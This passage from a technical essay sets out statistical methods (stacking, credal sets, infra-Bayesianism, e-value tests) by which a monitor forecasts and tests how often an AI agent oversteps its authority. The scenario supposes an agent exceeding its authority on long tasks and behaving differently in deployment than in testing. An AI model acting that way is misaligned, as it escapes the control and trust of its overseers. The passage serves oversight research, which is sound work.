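Yao and colleagues compare the methods on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. Their eight candidates have the correct variance but integer means from 1 to 8. The Bayes weights converge on the candidate with mean 3, which loses 0.08 nats per observation relative to the true distribution. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the candidates with means 3 and 4 reduce the loss to about 0.01. In the simulations, stacking had a better log score than Bayes except in extremely small samples. Adding more copies of the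 candidate with mean 4 worsened the Bayes predictions but had essentially no effect on stacking.

Yao and colleagues also tested regression models. When each of 15 models used only one of the 15 relevant variables, so that none was true, stacking predicted better than every alternative. When the list included the true structure, most methods found it with enough data. Bayesian averaging did much worse because it depends heavily on the priors for each model's parameters. Widening such a prior tenfold can divide a model's posterior probability by about ten without noticeably changing its predictions. Stacking had trouble in very small samples, and the approximation used to compute its weights was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

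Large Language Bayes has a language model write a list of candidate models, then weights them by how well they fit. The results above explain why *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking instead, since there is no reason to expect such a list to contain the true model.

A weighted average of models still can't match every true distribution. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) raises this limitation, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge. In their normal example, no weights give the true distribution exactly. Similarly, if the agent overstepped on one task in a thousand, no weighting of 1%, 10% and 50% could bring the forecast below 1%.

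Yao and colleagues would prefer a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases, and offer stacking for when such a model is too difficult to build. Riha et al. (2026), in *To select or not to select*, find support for this preference. They compared keeping the full model, under a carefully chosen prior, with Bayesian averaging, stacking and two ways of selecting a single model. The full model had the best expected performance over the range of effects they considered, although it could overfit when the true effect was small. The full model had the correct structure in that comparison, so the result doesn't show what to do when even the largest model is wrong.

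We can also gain from averaging while keeping the Bayesian guarantee by adding some fixed averages to the list of candidates. For each pair of the monitor's candidates, we could add averages with weights of 25/75, 50/50 and 75/25. This gives 12 candidates and raises the limit on regret from 1.10 to 2.48 nats. One of the new candidates forecasts 7.75%, which is almost exactly right. Over 10,000 tasks, the new mixture's expected log loss is at most about 2.6 nats above that of a forecaster who knows the overall rate, while the original mixture's would be about 36 nats above.

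### Weights that depend on the context

With one set of weights for all tasks, stacking still forecasts 7.6% for long tasks. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights vary with the input. It shows that stacking helps most when different models predict well for different inputs, as the monitor's candidates do.

For long tasks, equal weights on the 10% and 50% candidates give a forecast of 30%. For short tasks, weights of about 0.89 on the 1% candidate and 0.11 on the 10% candidate give 2%. Both forecasts are exactly right, although every candidate is wrong for every kind of task. The table compares the rules after the weights have settled.

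| Rule | Forecast for short tasks | Forecast for long tasks | Extra loss per 1,000 tasks (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, one set of weights | 10% | 10% | 72 |
| Stacking, one set of weights | 7.6% | 7.6% | 68 |
| Bayes, separate weights by length | 1% | 50% | 20 |
| Stacking, separate weights by length | 2% | 30% | 0 |

The extra loss is measured relative to a forecaster who knows both true rates. Separating the tasks by length removes most of it, and stacking removes the rest.

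Fitting separate weights for each context requires enough data in every context. Suppose the log contains only five tasks of some rare kind, all without a violation. Stacking on those tasks alone puts all the weight on the 1% candidate. But if the true rate were 30%, five tasks without a violation would happen about one time in six.

Hierarchical stacking reduces this problem by partial pooling, which pulls the weights in each context towards a shared average. It treats the log-odds between each candidate and a reference candidate in each context as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If σ is zero, all contexts share the same weights, and if σ is very large, each context gets its own. The method estimates μ and σ from the data, along with the weights. The more observations a context has, the further its weights can move from the shared average.

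Yao and colleagues applied the method to forecasting a US presidential election, where data from demographically similar states can help set each state's weights. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) uses it to combine models of stars. The weights depend on each star's measured properties and are partially pooled to reduce overfitting.

Context-dependent weights also help when the mix of tasks changes. If long tasks rose from 20% to 50% of all tasks, the overall violation rate would rise to 16%. A monitor with separate stacking weights for short and long tasks would forecast this new rate correctly, while one with a single set of weights would keep forecasting 7.6% until it refitted them.

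These weights give no protection if the agent behaves differently in deployment on the same kind of task. If it overstepped on 5% of long tasks in a test environment but 30% in deployment, stacking on the test log would still predict about 5%. A developer should therefore use logs from real deployment where possible. When behaviour changes over time, it is also safer to score forecasts that are each based only on earlier tasks, because leaving out one task at a time lets later tasks influence predictions of earlier ones.

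### Which rule suits which aim

The review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends ordinary Bayesian averaging when one of the models is true and notes that stacking can predict better when all of them may be wrong. For someone monitoring an AI system, the choice between the two methods also depends on how the forecasts will be used.

| Aim | Suitable rule | Main cost or condition |
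|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the best single candidate on any sequence | Bayes' rule | Gains little from averaging |
| Do the same when the best candidate changes | Fixed Share | A slightly larger regret |
| Predict the overall rate of a stable system | Stacking, or Bayes with averages on the list | Stacking may need hundreds of tasks |
| Predict rates for particular kinds of task | Hierarchical stacking | The log must record the context |
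| Interpret a fitted model whose noise assumptions may be wrong | SafeBayes | The answer can depend on the order of the data |
| Correct the width of an interval | Tempering with η = V/D | Only fixes the width, not the estimate |
| Find out which candidate is true | Bayes' rule | One of them must be true |

Instead of choosing one rule in advance, a monitor can run Bayes' rule, Fixed Share, stacking and hierarchical stacking side by side and combine their forecasts in an ordinary Bayesian mixture. This works because any rule that sets its weights using only past tasks also produces a probability for the next observation, so it can be treated as a model itself. If the four rules start with equal weights, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best rule by at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, on any sequence.

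## Predicting with ranges instead of single probabilities

All the rules so far, from Bayes' rule to stacking, give a single probability for the next task, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A forecast of 30% for long tasks could come from 300 violations in a thousand long tasks, or from equal weights on the 10% and 50% candidates before any long task has arrived. In the second case, the monitor may have good reason to think the rate is between 10% and 50%, but no good reason for the weights. It can then forecast the range instead of averaging.

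A range can be correct even when every candidate model is false. The agent oversteps on 30% of long tasks, which none of the three candidates predicts, but the claim "the rate on long tasks is between 10% and 50%" is correct. It would stay correct as long as the rate remained within that range, even if the rate varied from week to week or the agent changed its behaviour in response to reviews.

### Credal sets and worst-case decisions

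*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a credal set as a non-empty set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its own limits, such as the endpoints of a range) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). Convexity makes sense for someone who has no weights to assign to the distributions. If probabilities of 10% and 50% are both possible, and nothing favours either, then a coin toss between them, which gives 30%, is possible too. The term comes from Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley built a general theory of probability around such sets.

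An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. For a violation on a long task, these are 10% and 50%. For ten long tasks in a row without a violation, they are 0.1% and 35%. The true probability of such a run is 2.8%, and equal weights on the 10% and 50% candidates would give 17.5%, about six times as high.

The range becomes very wide when the claim doesn't specify everything the prediction depends on. The claim about long tasks covers only a fifth of all tasks, so it limits the overall violation rate only to between 2% and 90%. Adding the information that the rate on short tasks is between 1% and 12% narrows the overall range to between 2.8% and 19.6%.

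The usual rule for choosing an action with a credal set is to find each action's largest expected loss over all members of the set, then take the action for which this loss is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule in 1989 from axioms about preferences. The table applies it to the monitor's reviews, where a review again counts as a loss of 1 and an unreviewed violation as a loss of 10.

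| Kind of task | Range for the violation rate | Worst expected loss without review | Loss with review | True expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10% to 50% | 5.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Short | 1% to 12% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The rule requires a review for both long and short tasks. On long tasks, this doesn't increase the expected loss, because a review is at least as good as skipping it at every rate in the range. But reviewing 800 short tasks adds 800 to the monitor's loss, while skipping those reviews would add only 160 on average.

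### A bet worth refusing

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay, gives an example of how refusing to average can help. An opponent called Omega chooses which of two unrelated yes-or-no questions to ask a player. Each question has a 50% chance of "yes". The player can bet on "yes" or "no", winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or can refuse to bet. Omega is very good at predicting both the answers and the player's bets.

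Bob, a Bayesian, has a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes his bet affects none of them. Whichever question Omega asks, some answer looks at least 50% likely to him, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting. But Bob's bets would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks him a question he will get wrong. Across all rounds, he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round.

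The other player, Ingrid, keeps every joint distribution that gives each question a 50% chance of "yes". These include some in which Omega always finds the question she will get wrong. In the worst case, betting loses money and refusing loses nothing, so she refuses.

Bob could also avoid most of the loss while still using Bayesian methods. He could add a candidate in which Omega's choice depends on his bets, or apply Laplace's sunrise rule to his own wins. Under Laplace's rule, if he loses the first round, his estimated chance of winning is 33%, below the 47.6% he needs to break even, so he stops. Ingrid has the advantage of needing no theory of how Omega chooses. However, she would also refuse to bet if Omega chose by tossing a coin, when betting would earn 5 cents a round on average.

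### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that use sets of this kind. It grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment. Each hypothesis, called a law, is a set of environments that fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of people who learn that a hot stove burns their hands, and stop touching it, without having a complete model of the world.

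The theory judges an agent by its worst case within the law. It imagines an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, who knows the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and picks whichever permitted environment does the most harm over the agent's lifetime. For a policy π and a law Λ,

worst loss(π, Λ) = the largest expected loss of π in any environment that Λ permits,

regret(π, Λ) = worst loss(π, Λ) − the smallest worst loss that any policy can achieve under Λ.

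The agent's regret here is measured against someone who knows the law but not what Murphy will do, rather than against the best candidate in hindsight.

The definition of learnability discounts future losses. A loss t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, so an agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Losses are rescaled so that their total stays bounded. A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret under every law in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. If a class is learnable, an agent that looks far enough ahead can explore and still do almost as well as if it had known the law from the start.

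Some classes are not learnable. Suppose one of two first moves leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, and the agent has no way to find out which is which. No policy does well under both possibilities. But a class is learnable if, in each of its laws, every action has a fixed credal set of outcomes. The agent can learn such a class by mostly repeating the action with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often. Kosoy has also proved learnability for laws with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

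Several laws can be true at once, and the guarantee applies to each of them, which can remove much of the excess caution. Suppose the monitor's class also includes a second true law, that the rate on short tasks is between 1% and 3%. Under this law, skipping a review on a short task has an expected loss of at most 0.3. A monitor with low regret under every law must therefore bring its average loss on short tasks down to about 0.3 or less, so it can't review them all. If the class contains only the wider law, the monitor can review every short task forever and still have zero regret.

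For a run of fixed length, the guarantee takes a more familiar form. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied a game in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action, an adversary picks a distribution from that action's credal set, and the learner sees an outcome. Over T rounds, with rewards in place of losses,

regret = T · V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the best worst-case reward per round that any action offers under the true law. When the laws consist of suitable linear constraints on the average outcome, the regret grows roughly like √T. The average shortfall per round then falls tenfold when the run becomes a hundred times longer.

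Finding a learner that achieves this in a reasonable time is harder. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner for a linear case in which the possible actions and outcomes each fill a ball. (They report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved their bound from T^(2/3) to √T.) Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. A monitor that only chooses between reviewing and not reviewing avoids this difficulty, because the problem reduces to a standard one when the list of actions is short. An algorithm related to exponential weights solves that problem quickly.

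The guarantee also permits bad choices after unexpected good luck, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates with the hot stove. Suppose the agent's laws cover only the stove, so worst-case reasoning assumes that everything else goes as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. This luck outweighs the harm of a burn, so even if the agent now touches the stove, it still does better than the worst case. Low regret therefore doesn't rule out a policy that touches the stove after such luck.

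Adding laws that explain more of the good luck reduces this problem, but nobody knows how detailed they would need to be. The essay also notes that exactly optimal policies under a prior over laws are usually intractable to compute. It describes the general guarantees so far as "pretty weak", though better than those of classical theory. I think that is fair, and it means that infra-Bayesianism is currently more a way for a monitor to state partial knowledge than a method it can run.

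### Learning a range without modelling the rest

The results are stronger for forecasting without actions. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) considers a countable list of incomplete models, each of which is a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences. For example, a model might require every second observation to repeat the one before it and leave the others unconstrained. With probability 1, the forecasts get arbitrarily close to every set on the list that contains the true process. This holds however complex the unconstrained observations are, even if an adversary chooses them based on the forecasts.

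The method works like a betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets make money on average if the model is true and the forecast lies outside it. The forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model, its gamblers would win without limit, so the forecasts must approach the model. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist, but the proof doesn't show how long the learning takes or how to compute the probabilities efficiently.

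Ordinary mixtures can have trouble learning rules like this. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's mixture over computable processes can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before. They used the mixture's own predictions to choose the other bits in a way that keeps its probabilities for the repeated bits from approaching 1. The mixture does learn the rule if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

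Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a broader result for a mixture over programs that can consult a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use it. Suppose a computable rule gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, whatever the history so far. Let dₜ be the distance between the mixture's forecast and this range at step t, counted as zero inside the range. Then, for every process whose true probabilities stay within the bounds,

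2 · E[ Σ dₜ² ] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. The process itself need not be computable.

The proof uses the dominance inequality in a neat way:

1. Whenever the mixture's forecast falls outside the range, move it to the nearest endpoint. The adjusted forecasts form a new candidate.
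2. This candidate already belongs to the mixture's class, because a program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts and adjust them. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the candidate's by at most (K + C) · ln 2.
3. If the true probability lies in the range, each adjustment reduces the expected log loss by at least 2dₜ². The sum of these reductions can't exceed the limit in step 2.

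A monitor can apply this argument without an oracle. In the version of the example where only 5% of tasks are long, the monitor ends up forecasting 1% for them. Suppose it gives 10% of its weight to a new candidate that takes the monitor's forecast and, on long tasks, moves it into the range from 10% to 50%. The candidate's forecast and the monitor's forecast then depend on each other, but with a short list of candidates, finding them only requires solving one equation with one unknown. On each long task, the new candidate gains 0.62 nats on average over a forecast of 1%. After about four long tasks, it typically has more weight than the other candidates combined.

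The monitor's forecast for long tasks then rises to 10% and stops there, although the true rate is 30%. Both theorems guarantee that the forecast reaches the range, but they don't determine where in the range it should be.

Kosoy's forecaster handles more kinds of partial knowledge than Kusum's. It can use any convex set of distributions, such as the one given by the claim that the next symbol, out of four possible ones, will be odd, and it predicts the whole future at once. Kusum's result covers bounds on the probability of the next bit, with an extension to events over a fixed number of coming bits. But it gives a limit on the total error that depends on how complicated the bounds are, and it shows that a mixture can learn ranges without treating sets as hypotheses. Neither forecaster is practical, since Kusum's needs the oracle and Kosoy's paper doesn't address computation.

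### Bounding an agent's choices in new settings

The ranges so far came from someone's claim about the agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) instead derives ranges from the agent's past behaviour and its results. It assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the setting where people have observed the agent. Many world models fit the same observations but can give different predictions for a new setting. The paper keeps all of these models, without weights, and identifies the actions that the agent would not choose under any of them.

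In the simplest case, the new setting fixes some variable Z at a value z, the agent knows this, and utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For each action, the success rate that the agent's model predicts in the new setting must lie between

P(z and success) and P(z and success) + 1 − P(z),

where the probabilities are those observed for that action in the old setting. In the cases where Z already had the value z, fixing it there changes nothing, so the observed successes still count. In the remaining cases, the data don't show what would have happened, and the model could predict success in all of them or in none. The range is therefore 1 − P(z) wide.

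In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. The AI then chooses for new patients, who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. In the old data, treatment A always succeeded at that level and treatment B succeeded half the time.

| Treatment | Share of cases at that level | Share at that level with success | Range for the new patients |
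|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The ranges overlap, so A is better under some models that fit the data and B is better under others. An observer can't rule out either choice, even though A looked much better in every comparable case.

We can rule out B only if the lower end of A's range is above the upper end of B's. With these success rates, that requires more than two thirds of past cases to have been at the new level. Even if A had always succeeded at that level and B had always failed, the share would still have to exceed one half. So this bound can't rule out either action if the new condition was equally common under both and held in half of past cases or fewer.

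That makes it too wide for many safety questions. If a new customer sends the monitor's agent only long tasks, which were 20% of tasks before, the ranges are 0.8 wide. An observer using this bound couldn't rule out overstepping even if, on long tasks, overstepping had always failed and staying within authority had always succeeded.

Knowing more about the causes can narrow the ranges. If task length was random, and the agent's model treats it as random, we can learn from past long tasks what the model predicts for a customer who sends only long ones. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing a competent agent in several settings gives tighter bounds, which is a reason to test the agent directly on long tasks before deployment.

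Weaker assumptions widen the ranges. In the medical example, the expected utility of treatment A minus that of B could be as low as −0.4. This lower bound falls to −0.55 if the agent's model may be slightly wrong about the old setting, and to −0.64 if the agent pursues a goal that only correlates with the observed utility, for one assumed strength of correlation. If the observer knows only that something about Z will change, they can't use past behaviour to rule out any action.

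### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that a range is as arbitrary as a prior. Why should the monitor choose 10% to 50% rather than 15% to 45%? A range also leaves out information, since someone who thinks 30% is far more likely than 50% can't express this with two endpoints.

Data can contradict an endpoint of a range, but not a prior weight on a model that everyone knows to be false, because such a weight isn't a claim that could be right or wrong. If only 5 of 200 long tasks had ended in violations, a lower bound of 10% on the violation rate would be hard to defend, because it implies at least 20 violations on average. The endpoints can also come from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) argues that credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, can be inferred from several training sets collected under different conditions. A monitor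 could similarly use the lowest and highest violation rates among an agent's past customers as endpoints, though a new customer's rate may fall outside them.

The monitor could also list several ranges at once, such as 10% to 50%, 20% to 40% and 25% to 35%. Predictions from forecasters like Kosoy's and Kusum's approach every true range on the list, so a range that is too wide does no harm if a narrower true one is also listed.

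The objection that ranges make people too cautious is harder to answer. The monitor lost 640 on short tasks by using the worst-case rule. The rule depends only on the worst member of the set, so it gives the same decision about whether to review for a range of 1% to 50% as for a range of 49% to 50%. I think the rule makes sense for rare actions that could do irreversible harm, but much less for thousands of routine ones, where mistakes are tolerable and the monitor can learn from them.

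One commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubts that a complex truth is such a problem for learning. The commenter's example is a function that assigns a number to any network. Under one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group whose members are all connected to each other. Under the other, it is the size of the largest group with no connections between its members. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But a learner who can choose the network can ask about one where every member is connected to every other. The answer is the size of the whole network under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so one question identifies the truth. Someone replying on the same page accepts this but argues that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses broad enough for the real world would be both learnable and exactly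 right.

The Bayesian has a better argument from Kusum's theorem, which is that a forecaster may not need sets as hypotheses if a suitable mixture learns every computable range by itself. But the mixture still reports a single number, and the theorem shows only that this number is somewhere in the range. For long tasks, the range includes both 10% and 50%, which are on opposite sides of the guardrail's 15% threshold. When an action depends on the forecast, the monitor should therefore report the upper probability as well.

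## Testing whether every candidate is wrong

Posterior weights always sum to 1 and only rank the candidate models against each other, so they can't show that the whole list is wrong. The monitor's weights end up on the 10% candidate whether the agent oversteps on 10% of all tasks or on 2% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. To tell these cases apart, the monitor needs an absolute test, which compares a candidate with the data instead of with other candidates.

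### Simulating the agent

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, test a hypothesis about an agent by simulating it. If the hypothesis is correct, the agent's real actions should resemble random draws from the hypothesis. Their program works as follows:

1. At each step, draw an action at random from the probabilities that the hypothesis gives, based on the real history so far. Over time, this builds a simulated sequence next to the real one.
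2. Score both sequences, take the difference, and average the differences over all steps so far. One of their scores divides the probability of each action taken by the probability of the likeliest action.
3. Draw another 50 simulated sequences and compare each with the first simulated one, to learn how large a difference chance alone produces.
4. Fit a bell curve that may lean to one side to these chance differences. Reject the hypothesis if the curve's height at the real difference is below 1% of its peak.

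The ratio of heights in step 4 approximates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true. For a symmetric bell curve, the cutoff is about three standard deviations from the centre. A result falls that far out by chance about once in 400 times, so a single check is stricter than a 1% test.

The same test works for a whole mixture. Albrecht and colleagues show that a weighted list of types is equivalent to a single type that picks a member of the list at random, using the current weights, and acts as that member would.

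In the first experiments, the agents followed random sequences of probabilities and did not react to anything. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 steps, half with the correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With suitable scores, the program made the right decision at close to 100% of steps, whether the agent had 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. A score that compared only the overall frequency of each action worked very poorly when the hypothesis was wrong, because in the long run all these random agents use every action about equally often. Each step took less than a millisecond of computing time, or less than ten milliseconds when the program refitted the curve.

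The results were weaker for agents that adapt to another player. The program still judged correct hypotheses accurately, but its accuracy on wrong ones varied. Because the program only observes play, it can't detect errors about how the agent would respond to moves the other player never makes. When the other player moved at random, accuracy improved significantly, especially for agents controlled by decision trees. It stayed relatively low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks can give almost the same probabilities.

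The monitor would have this problem if its log contained only short tasks. No analysis of that log could reveal a 30% violation rate on long tasks, so someone would have to give the agent long tasks to find out.

### Choosing what to compare

Statisticians use a similar method called a posterior predictive check, which Rubin and Meng developed in the 1980s and 1990s. The analyst picks a candidate at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, simulates a dataset from it, and calculates a statistic, such as the number of violations. After repeating this many times, the analyst checks whether the statistic's value in the real data is unusual compared with the simulated values.

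The result depends on the statistic. After 1,000 typical tasks, nearly every simulated log comes from the 10% candidate.

| Statistic | Average in simulated logs | Real log | Chance of a result this extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations on all tasks | 100 | 76 | about 1% |
| Violations on the 200 long tasks | 20 | 60 | less than one in a trillion |

Only the second statistic leaves no doubt. With a constant-rate candidate, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's three scores depend only on the number and timing of violations, so they would miss the difference between short and long tasks. The monitor would have to add a score that uses task length.

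A posterior predictive check also uses the data twice, to set the weights and to test the result, and this can hide errors. If the monitor averaged over all constant rates, its posterior would settle near 7.6%. The simulated logs would average about 76 violations, so the first check would pass regardless of what the agent did on long tasks. The second check would still fail, with about 15 simulated violations against 60 real ones.

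### The problem of repeated looking

An operator who runs a monitor all day will want to test its candidates after every task, but an ordinary p-value is valid for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. With ten evenly spaced looks at the 5% level, the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at some point is about 19%, and with unlimited looks it approaches 100%.

Researchers sometimes check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace complaints about this practice to Feller, who noticed it in research on extrasensory perception in 1940. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012, 56% admitted to doing this.

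Albrecht and Ramamoorthy apply the 1% cutoff at each of 10,000 steps. They measure accuracy as the share of steps with the right decision, so briefly rejecting a correct hypothesis now and then hardly lowers it. But if a company shut down its agent at the first rejection, even one such mistake would cause a needless shutdown.

### Evidence as winnings

A newer approach measures evidence by how much money someone could make by betting against a hypothesis. Suppose a sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every task at the odds that hypothesis P implies. She decides how to bet by using another forecaster, Q, called the alternative. If the outcome is x, the bet multiplies her money by Q(x)/P(x). If P is true, the expected multiplier is

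Σ P(x) · Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1,

so she can't expect to gain. After n tasks, she has Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ).

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits her chance of ever becoming rich. If P is true,

probability that her money ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has 1/α. Her expected money is still at most 1, because every bet was fair. It is also at least 1/α times the probability that she reaches 1/α, so that probability is at most α.

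If the monitor rejects P when the sceptic has 100 units, it will therefore reject a true P with probability at most 1%, even if it checks after every task forever. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid because it holds whenever the monitor checks or stops. The tasks don't have to be independent, since P and Q may both use the whole history.

The sceptic's money is an e-process, which is a nonnegative running score whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the tested hypothesis is true. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far.

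### Betting against the whole list

No single series of bets can test all three candidates together. Each bet would have to offer no expected profit at the candidates' violation rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. The sceptic then could not expect to profit at any rate in between, including the true rates of 2% and 30%.

Ramdas and colleagues describe a way around this problem. The sceptic makes a separate series of bets against each candidate, and only the lowest of the resulting sums counts. If one candidate is true, the lowest sum can't exceed her money from betting against that candidate, so Ville's inequality still applies. If she uses the same alternative in every series, the lowest sum is

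Eₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ) / (the highest probability that any candidate gives to x₁…xₙ),

and the monitor rejects the whole list when Eₙ reaches 1/α.

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, proposed this kind of ratio for a sample of fixed size. They fit the alternative on one part of the data and compute the ratio on the rest. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a sequential version, in which the alternative predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In both versions, the analyst can choose the best candidate after seeing the data, but the alternative must predict each observation in the ratio without using it.

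*A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) explains that the ordinary likelihood ratio test also fits the alternative after seeing all the data. The test therefore needs a higher threshold to allow for overfitting, and for some complicated classes nobody has a practical way to calculate that threshold. With the universal ratio, a threshold of 1/α is always high enough.

Taking logarithms connects the test to regret:

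ln Eₙ = total log loss of the best candidate − total log loss of the alternative.

Rejecting the list at the 1% level requires the alternative's total loss to be at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, lower than the best candidate's. The monitor's own Bayesian mixture cannot serve as the alternative, because its total loss is never lower than the best candidate's.

Rejecting the three candidates also rejects every Bayesian mixture of them with fixed prior weights. This follows because an e-process for a set of distributions is also valid for every weighted average of them, a general result that *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) cites.

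### The monitor's test

Suppose someone suspects that task length matters and proposes the alternative "2% on short tasks and 30% on long ones", which is exactly right. The table shows how each outcome changes the sceptic's money when she bets against the 10% candidate.

| Outcome | Alternative's probability | Candidate's probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, no violation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
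| Short task, violation | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Long task, no violation | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Long task, violation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.00 |

A typical log of 65 tasks might have one violation among 52 short tasks and four among 13 long tasks. The sceptic would then have about 43,000 units from betting against the 1% candidate, 130 from betting against the 10% candidate, and 9 × 10¹³ from betting against the 50% candidate. All three sums are above 100, so the monitor rejects all three candidates at the 1% level. On the same log, Bayes' rule gives the 10% candidate 99.7% of the weight.

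If the alternative is true, each task adds to the evidence against a candidate, on average, the KL divergence of that candidate from the truth. For the 10% candidate, the nearest of the three, this is 0.072 nats per task, so reaching 4.6 nats takes about 64 tasks (4.6/0.072). The real average is a few tasks higher because the last multiplier usually carries the evidence past the threshold.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, checked this approximation in 200,000 simulated runs, using a coin that landed heads 65% of the time and a hypothesis of 50%. With a threshold of 100, the approximation gives an average of 100.8 flips, and the simulated average was 103.5. Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 66 flips. For the monitor, the paper's formula for the spread gives a standard deviation of about 39 tasks.

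The alternative doesn't have to be exactly right. If it is wrong, the average growth in evidence against the candidate is the candidate's divergence from the truth minus the alternative's divergence from the truth, as with the log-odds between two candidates. The next table shows this for the 10% candidate.

| Alternative | Growth per task (nats) | Tasks to reject at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on short tasks, 30% on long ones | 0.072 | 64 |
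| 5% on short tasks, 20% on long ones | 0.056 | 82 |
| 7.6% on all tasks | 0.0035 | about 1,300 |
| 10% on short tasks, 5% on long ones | −0.034 | probably never |

A rough guess that long tasks are more dangerous works almost as well as knowing the exact rates. The test is about twenty times as slow if we know the exact overall rate but not the role of length. With the last alternative, the evidence tends to shrink, even though the 10% candidate is just as wrong as before.

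### When the alternative has to be learned

The monitor would rarely have an alternative as good as "2% and 30%" in advance. It could instead use a learner, such as Laplace's sunrise rule with separate counts for short and long tasks. The test stays valid however badly the learner predicts, as long as each prediction uses only earlier tasks. But the learner's early mistakes reduce the evidence by about 4 nats by the time of a typical rejection, so the average number of tasks before rejection rises from 64 to about 120.

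Using raw frequencies instead of Laplace's rule could bankrupt the sceptic. If the first ten short tasks are clean, the observed violation rate is zero, so she would bet everything on the next short task being clean. A violation would then leave her with nothing to bet, and she could never recover, however strong the later evidence. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". Laplace's rule avoids it by never assigning a probability of zero.

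If the monitor instead fits the alternative on one part of the log and tests on the rest, as in the original method, the tasks used for fitting add no evidence. Fitting on too few tasks gives a poor alternative, and fitting on too many leaves little data for the test. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, study how to divide the data because the universal threshold can be very conservative, which makes false hypotheses harder to reject.

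People who disagree about what the list is missing can test several alternatives at once. The sceptic divides her starting money among them, and her total is still an e-process if she fixes the shares in advance. Dividing the money equally among ten alternatives lowers the logarithm of her final total by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, compared with putting everything on the best one. The monitor would need about 32 more tasks to make up 2.3 nats.

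Counting only the most successful alternative would break the guarantee. Polson and colleagues give the example of two gamblers who each start with 1 unit and bet all of it on a fair coin, one on heads and the other on tails. After the first toss, the richer gambler always has 2 units.

### What follows from a rejection

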